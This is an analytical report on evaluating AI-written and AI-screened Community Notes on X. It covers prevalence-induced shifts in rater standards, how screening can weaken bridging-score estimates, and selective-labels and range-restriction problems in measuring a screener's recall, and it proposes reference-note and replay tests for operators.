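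The example exaggerates the likely effect because it assumes that raters have no standard apart from the notes in this pool. According to the payments study, judgements of sweet drinks, wages and personalities support the general pattern. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies the theory to students' satisfaction with their universities, including with how long they wait for feedback on their work.

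### When bad items become rare

The experiment closest to note rating is in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018). In it, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals of about 25 words each. The researchers had used ratings from more than 350 other people to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout, while for the other half that share fell to about 4 per cent. The second group became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals as the session went on, but the first group's judgements of them stayed the same.

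The effect, *prevalence-induced concept change*, also appeared with simpler material. When blue dots fell from 50 to 6 per cent of those shown, people began to call purple dots blue. Warning them did not prevent this, nor did offering $10 to the five most consistent participants. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

Range-frequency theory could explain the effect, because removing most of the bad items leaves an ambiguous item ranked closer to the bad end. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Levari that supports this explanation. The effect shrank or disappeared when the few remaining items of the rare category were more extreme, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position.

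Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports two successful replications with colours. Lukas Roeseler wrote in March 2026 that he had reproduced the original analysis of the first dot study, but that a student he supervised had failed to replicate the study with online participants. This was an informal comment on the replication site of FORRT, an open-science organisation, not a published result. Albrecht and Spektor point out that the effect appears in judgements of women's body size but not men's, so it may depend on what people already believe about a subject.

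Research on visual search found the opposite reaction. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other items about equally well whether targets were rare or common, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. This shift was very large (a standardised difference of 1.80).

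The true shift is probably smaller than that. Small studies reported the most extreme shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Lapses of attention may also contribute to the shift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials. Volunteers who choose which notes to rate may be less prone to such lapses than participants who must work through hundreds of images.

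### Why feedback matters

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced both effects in the same people in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. The 51 online participants they analysed each judged dots once with feedback after every answer and once without. As blue dots fell from 50 to 10 per cent of those shown, people became less likely to call a given dot blue if they got feedback, as in visual search, and more likely if they didn't, as in Levari's experiments.

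Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "not blue" and compensate by answering "blue" more often, while people with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. A second experiment with shapes gave similar results, except that people who did the feedback condition first showed no concept change afterwards.

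Note raters get little feedback on whether the notes they rated were accurate. They can see later whether a note reached Helpful status, but that reflects what other raters thought. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of fake-ID checks, makes a similar point about security work, where no human check would be necessary if anyone knew the right answer straight away. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback that arrives only after a block of trials, although all the evidence on this came from one publication.

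On this evidence, note raters seem more likely to become strict about middling notes than to miss the remaining bad ones. But the shift towards strictness is often weak in realistic tasks. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, the shift was not statistically significant. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices on images of blood cells. Caruso and colleagues report that neither group shifted significantly without feedback.

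The change in what raters see on Community Notes is also smaller than in these experiments. X's own writer produced only 41 per cent of proposed notes in June 2026. Among human-written notes with enough ratings, only 9 per cent had Not Helpful status, though raters no doubt disliked many of the unresolved ones. The comparisons that Caruso and colleagues combined involved drops of 25 to 48 percentage points, and smaller drops went with smaller shifts.

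### How a changed standard distorts approval rates

Even a moderate shift could mislead an operator. In another invented example, notes are sound, middling or bad, and each rater rejects a note that seems worse than a threshold. How bad a note seems follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for sound notes, 1 for middling ones and 2 for bad ones. Before screening, the pool has 40 sound, 30 middling and 30 bad notes, the threshold is 1, and raters approve 53 per cent of the notes. Screening then replaces 20 of the bad notes with sound ones.

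| Threshold after screening | Sound notes approved | Middling notes approved | Bad notes approved | All notes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (1.0) | 84% | 50% | 16% | 67% |
| Stricter (0.5) | 69% | 31% | 7% | 51% |
| More lenient (1.5) | 93% | 69% | 31% | 80% |

If raters become stricter, the approval rate falls slightly, and the screen seems useless even though it removed two-thirds of the bad notes. If they become more lenient, the approval rate rises by 27 points, but about half of that rise comes from the lower standard, and raters also approve bad notes twice as often.

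A screener that predicts ratings would probably not reveal such a shift. The network behind Supernotes, for example, receives no information about which other notes a rater has seen, so its predictions would stay the same. Giving a model a memory may not solve this. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on sequences of items with correct labels. When one category became rare, the network identified only 61 per cent of the items in that category and was biased towards the common one, which is the opposite of human concept change.

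### What the field study of AI notes shows

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* compares screened AI notes with human notes on the same posts. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker's writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, for which humans wrote 1,332. The analysis uses 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters, with "somewhat helpful" counted as 0.5. A statistical model allows for differences between notes and between raters, and estimates the AI notes' advantage among raters with rater factor *f* as

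$$0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$$

where negative values of *f* are on the left and positive values on the right. On the right, the advantage falls from about 0.10 at the centre to zero at about 0.55. On the left, it is still 0.10 at −0.5 and reaches zero only at about −1.0. AI notes do worse beyond those points. The estimates for the extremes are less certain, since they depend on the curve having this particular shape.

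The AI notes did worse in the public verdicts, with 13.1 per cent becoming Helpful compared with 18.0 per cent of human notes. Timing explains at least part of this. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median AI note had 22 ratings and the median human note had 51, and the scoring algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

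To remove this difference, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. That left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18. After allowing for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019. The shares of AI and human notes that reached each verdict did not differ significantly. People who rated both an AI and a human note on a post gave them the same rating 71 per cent of the time. When the two ratings differed, raters preferred the AI note 54.4 per cent of the time.

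Having the same raters judge notes on the same posts is a good way to compare the notes, but it cannot show whether the raters' standards had changed. A clear AI note might have made the human note beside it look worse. Raters might also have used facts they learned from the first note to judge the second, and Li and Bakker do not know in which order people read the notes.

The comparison also measures the combined effect of the AI writer and its screen. The writer declined to write about 36 per cent of the posts it retrieved, so the comparison covers only the remaining posts. Its notes then had to pass ClaimOpinion, whereas nothing removed the most opinionated human notes. Li and Bakker could partly separate these effects by scoring the human notes with ClaimOpinion and comparing only those that would have passed. If the advantage of 0.10 shrank, the screen would account for some of it.

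The raters' reasons are also hard to interpret, because the tags they chose fit several explanations. On the same posts, raters who had reservations about a note said it was not needed in 36.6 per cent of cases for AI notes and 25.7 per cent for human ones, but they called the two kinds incorrect about equally often. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer often took jokes, satire and opinions too literally. Later arrival could also contribute, since a second note adds little if the first already covers the point. Stricter raters could produce the same pattern if, finding fewer faults in the wording, they started to question whether the note was needed at all.

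### What raters infer from an AI label

X labels notes by AI writers as AI-created, so raters in the field study responded to both the text and the label. Participants in the Supernotes experiment, who saw no labels, preferred the machine-written note far more often than raters on X did. The label might explain some of that gap, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

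The label could also affect one side more than the other. Right-leaning raters may have given AI notes a smaller advantage because they distrust AI, because they distrust the news outlets those notes cite, or because of the wording. The study included no unlabelled AI notes that could separate these reasons.

Over time, raters can also come to see a label as a sign of quality. Only 1.1 per cent of the AI notes in the study got Not Helpful status, compared with 4.1 per cent of the human notes. A rater who notices this may expect labelled notes to be sound and check them less carefully. Telling raters that a second model has checked the note could strengthen that expectation.

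An operator could test both by showing the same notes to randomly chosen groups of raters and varying only the label: none, "written by AI", or "written by AI and checked by a second model". Some of the notes should contain a factual error, because higher ratings for accurate notes could reflect justified trust. If the label mentioning the check raised ratings for the false notes, that would be a reason not to advertise the check. It would be better to run this test on a recruited panel, with a full explanation afterwards, than on the live platform, where contributors rely on the labels.

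### The reference-note test

An operator can test whether screening changes raters' standards by putting the same *reference notes* into pools screened at different strengths and comparing the ratings those notes receive. Because the reference notes are identical, any difference beyond chance must come from the notes around them.

The operator could build three pools of notes, one unscreened, one lightly screened and one strictly screened, and assign each rater to one at random. Each rater should see only one pool because, in the skin-lesion study, one block of trials affected judgements in the next. A rater would see 48 notes from the pool and 12 reference notes, of which four are sound, four middling and four bad. Independent reviewers would choose the reference notes in advance, without using the screener. Most of the reference notes should appear late in the session, after raters have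 got used to the pool. Labels and post types should be the same in every pool, and raters should get no feedback, because feedback can reverse the effect.

The pattern across the three types is more informative than the average:

| Reference-note ratings under stricter screening | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Middling notes fall most, sound notes may fall slightly | Raters have become stricter |
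| All three rise, middling and bad notes most | Raters have become more lenient |
| Bad notes rise, the others stay the same | Raters check less carefully |
| No clear change | Any effect is too small for this test to detect |

The operator should also report the results separately for each side of the main axis. A shift that all raters share may have little effect on final scores, because the scoring model estimates general leniency on its own, but a shift on only one side would change which notes appear to bridge the divide.

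In Li and Bakker's model, leniency varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the unexplained part of each rating has a standard deviation of 0.30. On these rough figures, the operator needs about 76 raters per pool for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.10 in one type of note, and about 305 per pool for a shift of 0.05. At 1.5 minutes per rating, the three pools would take about 340 hours in total for the larger shift and 1,370 for the smaller one. The 340-hour test is a sensible start, since a shift of 0.10 would be as large as the AI notes' whole advantage among centrist raters.

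Outside operators can't control which notes contributors on X see, so they would have to recruit a panel. X could vary the notes it shows contributors, but it should keep deliberately false reference notes off the live platform.

The reference notes also change the pool slightly. With four bad notes in 60, even the strictest pool is about 7 per cent bad, which could hide part of the effect. But adding bad notes could also be a remedy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) examines inserted items as a way to prevent missed targets, and in Levari's 2022 experiment, extreme examples helped keep people's standards stable. If the test shows that raters have become stricter, an operator could add a few clearly bad practice notes to each session and tell raters afterwards which they were.

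## Checking whether bridging scores still separate agreement from majority support

Screening can change which notes reach Helpful status even if every rater judges as before. The scoring model has to estimate which raters usually disagree, and it can do this only from notes that divide them. If screening removes most of those notes, the model has less data for this estimate. In the extreme case, the helpfulness score measures only majority support.

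### What the model learns from divisive notes

When raters on both sides approve a note, their ratings are identical and don't show anyone's viewpoint. A newcomer who has marked ten such notes helpful could belong to either side. The rating model then sets this person's rater factor near zero, because it penalises factors further from zero and a larger one wouldn't improve the fit to these ratings.

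The published penalty of 0.03 determines how strong this pull is. Let S be the average squared note factor of the notes a person has rated. If the model already knows those note factors and the person's leniency, and the ratings contain no noise, it estimates the rater factor as

$$\hat{f}_u = f_u \cdot \frac{S}{S + 0.03}$$

A rater whose true factor is 1 has an estimated factor of 0.89 after rating ten notes with factors of 0.5 or −0.5. If only one of the ten notes is that divisive and the rest have factors of zero, the estimate is 0.45. If all ten are mildly divisive, with factors of 0.1 or −0.1, it is 0.25.

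The pull towards zero may be stronger for people with few ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* describes a penalty on notes that stays the same however many ratings a note has. If the penalty on raters works the same way, it moves a newcomer's factor further towards zero than that of someone who has given a thousand ratings.

The participants in the Supernotes experiment had no rating history, so De and colleagues needed the ten divisive notes to place them.

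### A note that only one side approves

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's algorithm on the full public data and obtained a μ of 0.17. In an invented example with that value, group A makes up 80 per cent of a note's raters and group B the other 20 per cent. Everyone in A approves the note and everyone in B rejects it. If the model knows that A's raters have a factor of +1 and B's a factor of −1, it can fit the ratings exactly:

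$$0.17 + i_n + f_n = 1$$

$$0.17 + i_n - f_n = 0$$

The solution is i_n = 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33 and f_n = 0.50. The score is below 0.40, so the note does not get Helpful status. The score would be the same whether A had 50 or 95 per cent of the raters.

If all the rater factors are zero, viewpoint can't explain any of the ratings. The helpfulness score is then the average rating minus μ, or 0.80 − 0.17 = 0.63, which is well above the threshold, so the same ratings from a one-sided majority now count as agreement.

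This calculation leaves out the raters' leniency, the penalties on the note's own values, and a second condition for publication. Truong and colleagues describe this condition, which requires the note factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The table adds the penalties and this condition. In each row, raters in A have the positive factor and raters in B have the negative one.

| Rater factors | Helpfulness score | Note factor | Meets both conditions |
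|---|---|---|---|
| All at ±1 | 0.28 | 0.52 | No |
| All at ±0.5 | 0.31 | 0.92 | No |
| All at ±0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | No |
| All at zero | 0.55 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Half of each group at ±1, half at ±0.25 | 0.38 | 0.53 | No |
| Half of each group at ±1, half at zero | 0.44 | 0.41 | Yes |

If all the rater factors shrink together, the note factor grows to compensate, and the note fails the second condition. The note meets both conditions only once the rater factors fall to about 0.04. Shrinkage across all raters is therefore less dangerous than the contrast between 0.33 and 0.63 suggests.

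A mixture of well-placed raters and raters at zero is riskier. In this example, the note meets both conditions once slightly more than a third of each group is at zero. But even weak evidence about those raters helps. If the poorly placed half are at ±0.25 instead of zero, the note meets neither condition.

### How X's code places new raters

X's public scoring code avoids part of this problem by leaving out ratings from anyone who doesn't have a factor yet when it scores notes, instead of giving newcomers a default factor of zero. It learns rater factors only from people with at least ten ratings, on notes with at least five raters. It then keeps those factors fixed while scoring notes and estimates only the notes' values.

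However, the minimum of ten applies to all ratings, including ratings of uncontroversial notes. Someone who has rated ten broadly supported notes can get a factor near zero and then count as a centrist. They will also tend to pass the check on agreement with past verdicts, since almost everyone agreed about those notes.

The code has another precaution for raters who have few notes in common. It first fits the model to notes rated mostly by one designated group, then uses the result as a starting point for everyone else. According to a comment in the code, some sets of raters can otherwise switch sides relative to one another from run to run. A screen could make this switching more likely if it removed notes that connect otherwise separate groups of raters.

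The code's existing check on prediction error would probably not detect the loss of divisive notes. It stops the code if the first fit's error is above 0.16, but notes that everyone approves are easy to predict, so removing divisive notes would lower the error.

Another safeguard depends on the same factors. X uses a second model to predict whether a note that qualifies for Helpful status will soon lose it, and can delay the note for up to 180 minutes while more ratings arrive. This model counts ratings separately for raters with factors above 0.3, below −0.3 and in between. If a rater's factor shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, their ratings move to the middle group. Since March 2025 the model has also used ratings of other notes on the same post, so it has less data if a screen lets only one note through. These effects are limited because the main rating model still determines the final status.

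### How the mix of notes and raters affects scores

Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew every note's true helpfulness and factor. They labeled a note helpful if its true values met both conditions for publication, and compared that label with the algorithm's decision.

In a small simulation, 2,000 people each rated the same 2,000 notes. Fewer than one note in 20 was strongly divisive, with a factor beyond 0.5 in either direction. The algorithm still failed to publish only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes, and 7 per cent of the notes it published were unhelpful. Plenty of ratings can therefore make up for a shortage of strongly divisive notes.

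The main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings, with the ratings spread unevenly, as they are on X. The average rater rated about 170 notes instead of 2,000. The algorithm failed to publish roughly 40 per cent or more of the helpful notes. Sparser ratings are a likely cause, although the notes also varied more in helpfulness.

When the notes were highly polarised and the raters were not, almost 80 per cent of published notes were unhelpful. This favours screening, since removing divisive notes makes the pool less polarised. But the figure is high partly because of how "unhelpful" is defined. Any note with a true factor beyond 0.5 counts as unhelpful, and a highly polarised pool contains many such notes.

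Greater polarisation among the raters had the opposite effect, reducing the share of published notes that were unhelpful, probably because large differences between raters are easier to detect. Both kinds of error also became less common when raters mostly rated notes from the other side, and more common when they stuck to notes from their own side.

In each simulation, the algorithm learned about raters from the same mix of notes that it scored. Truong and colleagues did not simulate an AI screen, which could result in the model learning from mild notes and then scoring a divisive one that the screen missed. Their results show that the composition of the pool matters, but not whether a screen helps more by removing polarised notes than it hurts by weakening the rater factors.

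### Where the effect should appear first

The harm is probably small for established raters on X, because the ratings they made before X admitted the first AI writer still help to place them today. The data used by Truong and colleagues contain 133 million of these earlier ratings, from 1.15 million people.

Human writers also continue to submit notes without an AI screen. R Street reports that among notes that reached a verdict, 68.5 per cent of human notes were Helpful, compared with 88.8 per cent of AI notes. This is only indirect evidence that human notes are more divisive. A note can also be rated Not Helpful because both sides reject it, and such a note reveals no more about the raters' viewpoints than one both sides approve. The most divisive notes often never reach a verdict, so these percentages leave many of them out.

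New raters have no such history, so they are the first group to check, followed by new topics. X's code runs separate models for some topics. These models learn only from ratings on their own topic, and because there are fewer of those, they can skip the check on raters' past agreement. In March 2025, X gave notes more time to collect ratings when a topic model's confidence was still low. If a screener rejected most divisive notes on a new topic, such a model would have little evidence about who disagrees on it.

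The risk is even greater for a new programme that screens notes from its first day, because it has no archive of divisive ratings. Truong and colleagues report that Meta and TikTok have adopted X's core algorithm but do not give researchers access to their data, so outsiders could not check either platform for the problem.

### Replaying old ratings without the rejected notes

An operator can estimate the effect by rerunning the algorithm on old ratings as if a screener had been in place. The June 2025 data are a good choice because they predate AI writers. The test has five steps:

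1. Run the screener on every note in the data and mark the ones it would have rejected. Use a version that did not train on these notes' verdicts.
2. Fit the model twice, once to all the notes and once only to those the screener passed.
3. Keep each set of rater values and μ fixed, and use it to score every note from all available ratings, including the notes the screener rejected.
4. Count the changed verdicts, separating notes that gain Helpful status from notes that lose it.
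5. Repeat the test several times with randomly chosen notes removed instead. Remove the same number of notes each time, with similar numbers of ratings.

Step 3 keeps each note's ratings, so most changes must come from the model's estimates of the raters. Some raters will have fewer than ten ratings left and drop out of the scoring, and the random removals show how much of the change this explains. If removing the rejected notes changes 2 per cent of verdicts and removing random notes changes 1.5 per cent, only the remaining half a percentage point is due to the kind of note the screener rejects. The operator should also rerun the scoring on the full, unchanged data, since the rerun for *Request a Note* differed from the actual statuses in 0.3 per cent of cases.

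The most worrying changes are notes that gain Helpful status even though raters on one side, as defined by the rater factors from the full data, mostly rejected them. In those cases, the scoring has counted majority support as agreement. Some notes are also likely to lose Helpful status. Removing weak notes raises the average rating, and the model attributes part of that rise to μ and to the raters' leniency, so a note with the same ratings can get a lower helpfulness score.

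Overall totals could hide both effects, so the operator should report results separately for new raters, topics and languages. Testing only how the model handles new raters takes less work. To simulate them, the operator gives the model only ten ratings from each established rater, all on notes the screener would pass, and checks whether it still puts those raters on the correct side.

The published simulations by Truong and colleagues and a recalculation in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* come close to a replay test, but neither simulates an AI screen. The recalculation kept only people who had rated every note on a post. It left 2.4 per cent of AI notes and 1.9 per cent of human notes with Helpful status, largely because each note had fewer ratings. This effect of having fewer ratings is why a replay test needs the random removals.

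The public data also have gaps. According to the Birdwatch data guide, later downloads leave out deleted notes and ratings, though a separate file keeps the dates and status history of deleted notes that the algorithm had scored. Old snapshots can fill some of these gaps, but each contains only notes and ratings that were at least 48 hours old when it came out. A note that the Community Writer deletes on its first day may therefore never appear in a snapshot.

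Those withdrawn notes could be informative, since conflicting early ratings are one reason to predict that a note will fail. X should state whether its scoring runs keep ratings on deleted notes. If they do, a note withdrawn after five or more ratings can still help estimate its raters' viewpoints; otherwise, that evidence about who disagrees is lost. This doesn't affect notes withdrawn after three or four ratings, because they fall below the minimum of five.

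A replay test also assumes that people would have rated the remaining notes the same way and would not have used the time saved to rate other notes. It can't detect a change in the raters' own standards, so the reference-note test is needed for that.

If the model places new raters poorly, the operator can ask each of them to judge ten past notes that divided people, as De and colleagues did. This takes about 15 minutes. The notes should come from both sides and cover several topics, so that the model's estimate of a rater's position on the main axis doesn't instead reflect their view on one subject or their general leniency.

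## What approvals of screened items can and cannot show about the screener

Suppose that raters' standards have held steady and the scoring model still places raters correctly, so a note with Helpful status really does have support from both sides. An operator might then point to the Helpful notes as proof that the screen works. That argument mixes up three claims:

- this note has cross-group approval;
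- the screener passes good notes;
- the screener does not discard good notes.

Human approval of a note is direct evidence that the note is good. Li and colleagues base trust in Community Notes on who evaluates the notes, and their argument holds for individual notes. Approvals also show what share of the notes the screener passes are good, which is its precision. They provide no evidence that the screener avoids discarding good notes, because nobody rated the ones it discarded.

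### The two unobserved cells

Miller and colleagues' June counts of posts in the Community Writer's largest feed fill the top row of this table but leave two cells in the bottom row unknown.

| | Helpful note | No Helpful note | All posts with a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note submitted | 946 | 8,035 | 8,981 |
| Nothing submitted | Unknown | Unknown | 67,806 |

Precision needs only the top row, and 946 out of 8,981 is 10.5 per cent. Recall is the share of all notes humans would approve that the screener lets through, so it also depends on the number of lost approvals in the bottom row. If raters would have approved a note on a share *q* of the 67,806 posts, then

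$$\text{recall} = \frac{946}{946 + 67{,}806\,q}$$

| Share raters would have approved (*q*) | Lost approvals | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 68 | 10.5% | 93% |
| 1% | 678 | 10.5% | 58% |
| 5% | 3,390 | 10.5% | 22% |
| 10.5% | 7,142 | 10.5% | 12% |

Every row fits the published figures equally well. In the last row, raters would have approved the discarded notes as often as the submitted ones, so the operator could have done just as well by picking posts at random. Precision alone therefore can't show that a screener has any skill. Some indirect evidence suggests that this one does, since its notes did as well in the largest feed, where misleading posts are rarer, as in the smallest. The Notable Post Model, which picks posts before drafting, probably accounts for part of this result.

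Recall drops below half once *q* exceeds 1.4 per cent, which is not an extreme assumption. R Street found that 8.9 per cent of human notes became Helpful without AI screening. But human writers choose which posts to write notes on, and users have shown less demand for notes in the largest feed, so the rate for the discarded drafts is probably lower.

The calculation could understate recall, because some of the 67,806 posts came back in a smaller feed and may have received a Helpful note there. But it includes only posts that had a draft, which leaves out the 566,240 that the Notable Post Model removed and about 39,800 for which the writers declined to draft anything. If any of those could have had a Helpful note, the recall of the whole pipeline is lower than the table suggests.

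The top row shows that raters don't approve whatever the AI sends them. Nearly nine in ten posts with a submitted note ended without a Helpful one, even though those notes had passed every automatic check. Raters didn't refuse all of these notes, since some attracted too few ratings and the Deletion Model withdrew others early. Still, the raters' selectivity makes each approval more informative about the note. It doesn't help estimate the screener's recall, because strict raters might still have approved thousands of the notes they never saw.

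### Selective labels

Computer scientists call outcomes of this kind *selective labels*. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. If an algorithm would have released someone the judge kept in jail, no record can show whether the judge or the algorithm was right.

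The gap is one-sided, as D'Amour (2025) explains from his own experience in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. As a graduate student, he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning to decide on small loans. Its data came from loans that human officers had approved. He could check whether borrowers had defaulted when the model was stricter than the officers, but not when it was more lenient, because no loan had been made in those cases.

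The operator of a note screener can easily test a stricter version on past submissions, because people have already rated the notes it would remove. A more lenient version would pass drafts that have no ratings. Without further assumptions, the operator can only work out the best case, in which raters would have approved none of those drafts, and the worst case, in which they would have approved all of them. For the largest feed, this means recall could be anywhere from 1.4 to 100 per cent.

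Lakkaraju and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using differences in leniency between judges. They take the defendants a lenient judge released, use the algorithm to select more of them for detention until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compare the outcomes. The Community Writer also has lenient and strict thresholds, but it applies them to different feeds, so a difference in approval could come from the posts as easily as from the threshold.

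D'Amour also points out that the two kinds of error harm different people. A bad loan costs the lender money, while refusing someone who would have repaid mostly hurts the applicant. Likewise, a weak note that gets through wastes raters' time and lowers the operator's hit rate, so the operator soon notices. When the screener rejects a note that raters would have approved, readers miss the correction and have no way of knowing.

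### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers identified this problem decades earlier and named it *verification bias*. Patients with abnormal scans usually get a biopsy, which settles whether they have the disease, but patients with normal scans usually don't. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method to correct for this bias in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate the bias with an invented cancer screening programme in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*.

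| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

A test's *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of diseased patients it detects. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others, so most of the missed cancers are absent from the data.

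Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which implies about 67 cases among the 100 patients with abnormal scans. An eighth of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which implies 50 cases among the 400 patients with normal scans. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57 per cent.

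The uncorrected calculation is even more misleading for a note screener. Every note that raters approved had first passed the screen, so the screener appears to have caught all 946 good notes. Any screener would score 100 per cent on this measure, even one that picked drafts at random. The correction can't help because it needs ratings of at least a few rejected drafts, just as it needs biopsies of at least a few patients with normal scans. The Community Writer's published figures include no such ratings, so the formula would divide zero by zero.

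With only a handful of such ratings, the formula would be usable but its result would be unstable. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies raises the corrected sensitivity from 77 to 87 per cent. They also cite a real study of a test for human papillomavirus, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 per cent because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70 per cent.

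Experienced researchers often overlook verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 found unrecognised verification bias in 26 per cent. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54 per cent.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that standard corrections for missing outcomes fail when some cases have no real chance of getting a label. It proposes inferring those labels where experts consistently make the same decision, provided there is reason to think the consistency comes from expertise. When the Helpfulness Rejector turns down a draft in all five of its runs, that consistency isn't good evidence of expertise, because the runs share one model's blind spots. The operator also can't assume that the rejections are sound, since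 that is what they want to find out.

### When good results do not carry over

A model can perform well on cases that got through an earlier selection and worse than chance on the rest. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show this in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* with three models that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They trained the models to predict who would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed, using patients who had undergone an invasive heart examination. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.50. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among such patients, but only 0.38 to 0.48 among patients who had had neither that examination nor a stress test.

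This happens because of how doctors select patients. Someone with a normal ECG gets the invasive examination only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms or a blood test result. Among examined patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with a high rate of disease. The models learn to treat it as a warning sign, even though it is reassuring among everyone else.

Schubert and colleagues had to use a different outcome for the unexamined patients, serious cardiac events within 30 days. This probably explains some of the drop, but is unlikely to explain all of it. For these patients, models trained only on types of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG still had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71, while one trained on unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.31.

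The same thing could happen with notes. Suppose drafts that cite little-known websites pass only if a separate check confirms that the site has the original of a disputed picture. Raters would like the notes that pass, and a new screener trained on their ratings might learn to score drafts higher for citing little-known sites. If the operator then ran that screener before the picture check, it would give high scores to many drafts whose sources prove nothing.

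### Why a good screener can look weak

Testing a screener only on the notes it passed can also make it look worse than it is. Those notes all had high predicted helpfulness scores, and because the predictions differ so little, most of the variation in actual scores comes from things the screener can't predict. An operator who compares predicted and actual scores might therefore find a weak correlation and wrongly conclude that the predictions are nearly useless.

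Psychologists call this *range restriction*. It affects university admission tests, for example, because only admitted applicants get grades. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people it admitted.

If *r* is the correlation between predicted and true scores across all drafts, the correlation among the rated drafts is

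$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where *u* is the standard deviation of the predictions for rated drafts divided by the standard deviation for all drafts. If the predictions follow a normal distribution and only the top 12 per cent go to raters, *u* is 0.42. That is close to the share of drafted posts in the largest feed that had a note submitted.

| Drafts that people rate | True correlation 0.3 | True correlation 0.6 | True correlation 0.8 |
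|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Top 50% | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Top 12% | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Top 1% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

A fairly good screener's correlation of 0.6 drops to 0.30 when people rate only the 12 per cent of drafts it scores highest. An operator who saw the lower figure might replace the screener with a worse model that had been tested on a fuller range of drafts.

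Because the screener has already scored every draft, the operator can easily calculate *u* and apply the formula in reverse, which corrects an observed correlation of 0.30 back to 0.6. This correction assumes that predictions and true scores follow the same straight line below the threshold as above it, with errors of the same size. If the screener badly underrates one framing, most drafts with that framing will fall below the threshold, and the corrected correlation will be too high.

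The standard formula also fits some of the data on notes poorly. It applies to continuous measures such as the helpfulness score, but Helpful status is a yes-or-no outcome. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* examines methods for yes-or-no outcomes. The formula also assumes that one prediction decides which drafts people rate, while the Community Writer uses several checks.

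### When the screener learns from its own choices

These errors can grow if a screener learns from the results of the drafts it passed. The clearest example in the Community Writer is the Recent Context Rejector, which compares each draft with the system's 100 latest Helpful notes and 100 latest failures. A draft that never went to raters can't appear on either list. X uses the Community Writer's own notes for these lists because the public status data arrive 48 hours late.

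In the invented crime example, some drafts explained that the police had changed how they record offences. Suppose two such notes fail because the posts were jokes that needed no correction. Both go on the list of failures, and the rejector starts blocking drafts with the same explanation, including drafts for serious posts. The blocked drafts cannot join the Helpful list, so the rejector's lists contain two failures and no successes for that explanation.

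Two features of the design limit the damage. The prompt tells the model to reject a draft only if it matches a specific pattern in earlier failures, so an unfamiliar draft should get through. The lists also change quickly. The Community Writer had Helpful notes on about 130 posts a day in June, so its latest 100 successes cover less than a day. The rejector may keep rejecting drafts about recording practices until 100 newer failures have replaced the two bad examples, but then such drafts can pass again.

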